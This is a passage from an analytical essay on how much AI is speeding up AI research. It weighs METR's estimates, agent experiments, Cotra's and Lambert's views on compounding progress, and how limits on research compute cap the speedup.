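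The findings may therefore apply only loosely to capabilities research, where experiments have measurable outcomes. Developers could train a model to predict the outcomes of thousands of past experiments, which they can't do for safety proposals whose value is a matter of opinion. A more direct test would be to give a model two finished experiments with the results hidden and have it predict which one worked better. The 300 pairs of training datasets in *DataDecide* would be suitable.

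Human judgement also has limits in capability research. Narang and colleagues rebuilt transformer changes that experienced researchers had thought worth publishing, and most of the changes did not help in the new codebase.

Weak judgement matters much less when researchers can run many tests. The safety agents did as well with their own starting ideas as with those of experts, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best. A company can't try that many options when choosing what to put into its next flagship model. For now, AI's poor results on TASTE are a reason to expect that AI systems doing research will still need many tests.

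### Whether the speedup will compound

Cotra expects researchers to speed up further as AI improves, and notes that a naive extrapolation of this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, takes the opposite view in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He argues that an explosion in AI progress requires three things: models must be able to keep improving their successors, each generation must bring a larger improvement than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency. He expects AI to become central to building AI, but he also expects enough friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. He thinks adding compute and agents brings more loss and repetition.

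The safety agents' ideas became slightly less varied over time, even though the agents shared a record of what the others had tried. Their scores still kept rising, at least within the 48 hours. METR's estimate that the pace doubled also counts against strictly linear progress, but one doubling doesn't show that the pace will keep rising. The friction Lambert describes includes much more than testing, so progress could level off as he predicts without testing being the cause.

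The speedup so far is too small to show whether compute for tests will become a firm limit. Suppose labour and research compute have equal weights and the amount of research compute stays fixed. The table compares an elasticity of 1 with one of 0.71, a value at which no amount of labour could make research more than six times faster:

| Increase in research labour | Research speedup, elasticity 1 | Research speedup, elasticity 0.71 |
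|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.9 times |

Cotra puts Anthropic at about ten times the labour, and at that level the difference between the two cases is smaller than METR's range of uncertainty. At a hundred times the labour, researchers could easily tell the cases apart if they also knew how much research compute had grown. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also makes compute a condition, stating that the trend leads to an AI that can develop its own successor if the trend goes far enough and there is "enough compute".

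One Anthropic employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. Hiring more researchers would achieve little if they were mostly waiting for tests. But this is one person's opinion, and the new staff may have brought better ideas, not just more ideas.

A shortage of whole-system tests should also slow some kinds of research more than others. Work on harnesses needs no training, so it should speed up most, followed by post-training and then pre-training. METR saw internal measures of both pre-training and reinforcement learning, but the published assessment doesn't give separate figures for how much each stage sped up.
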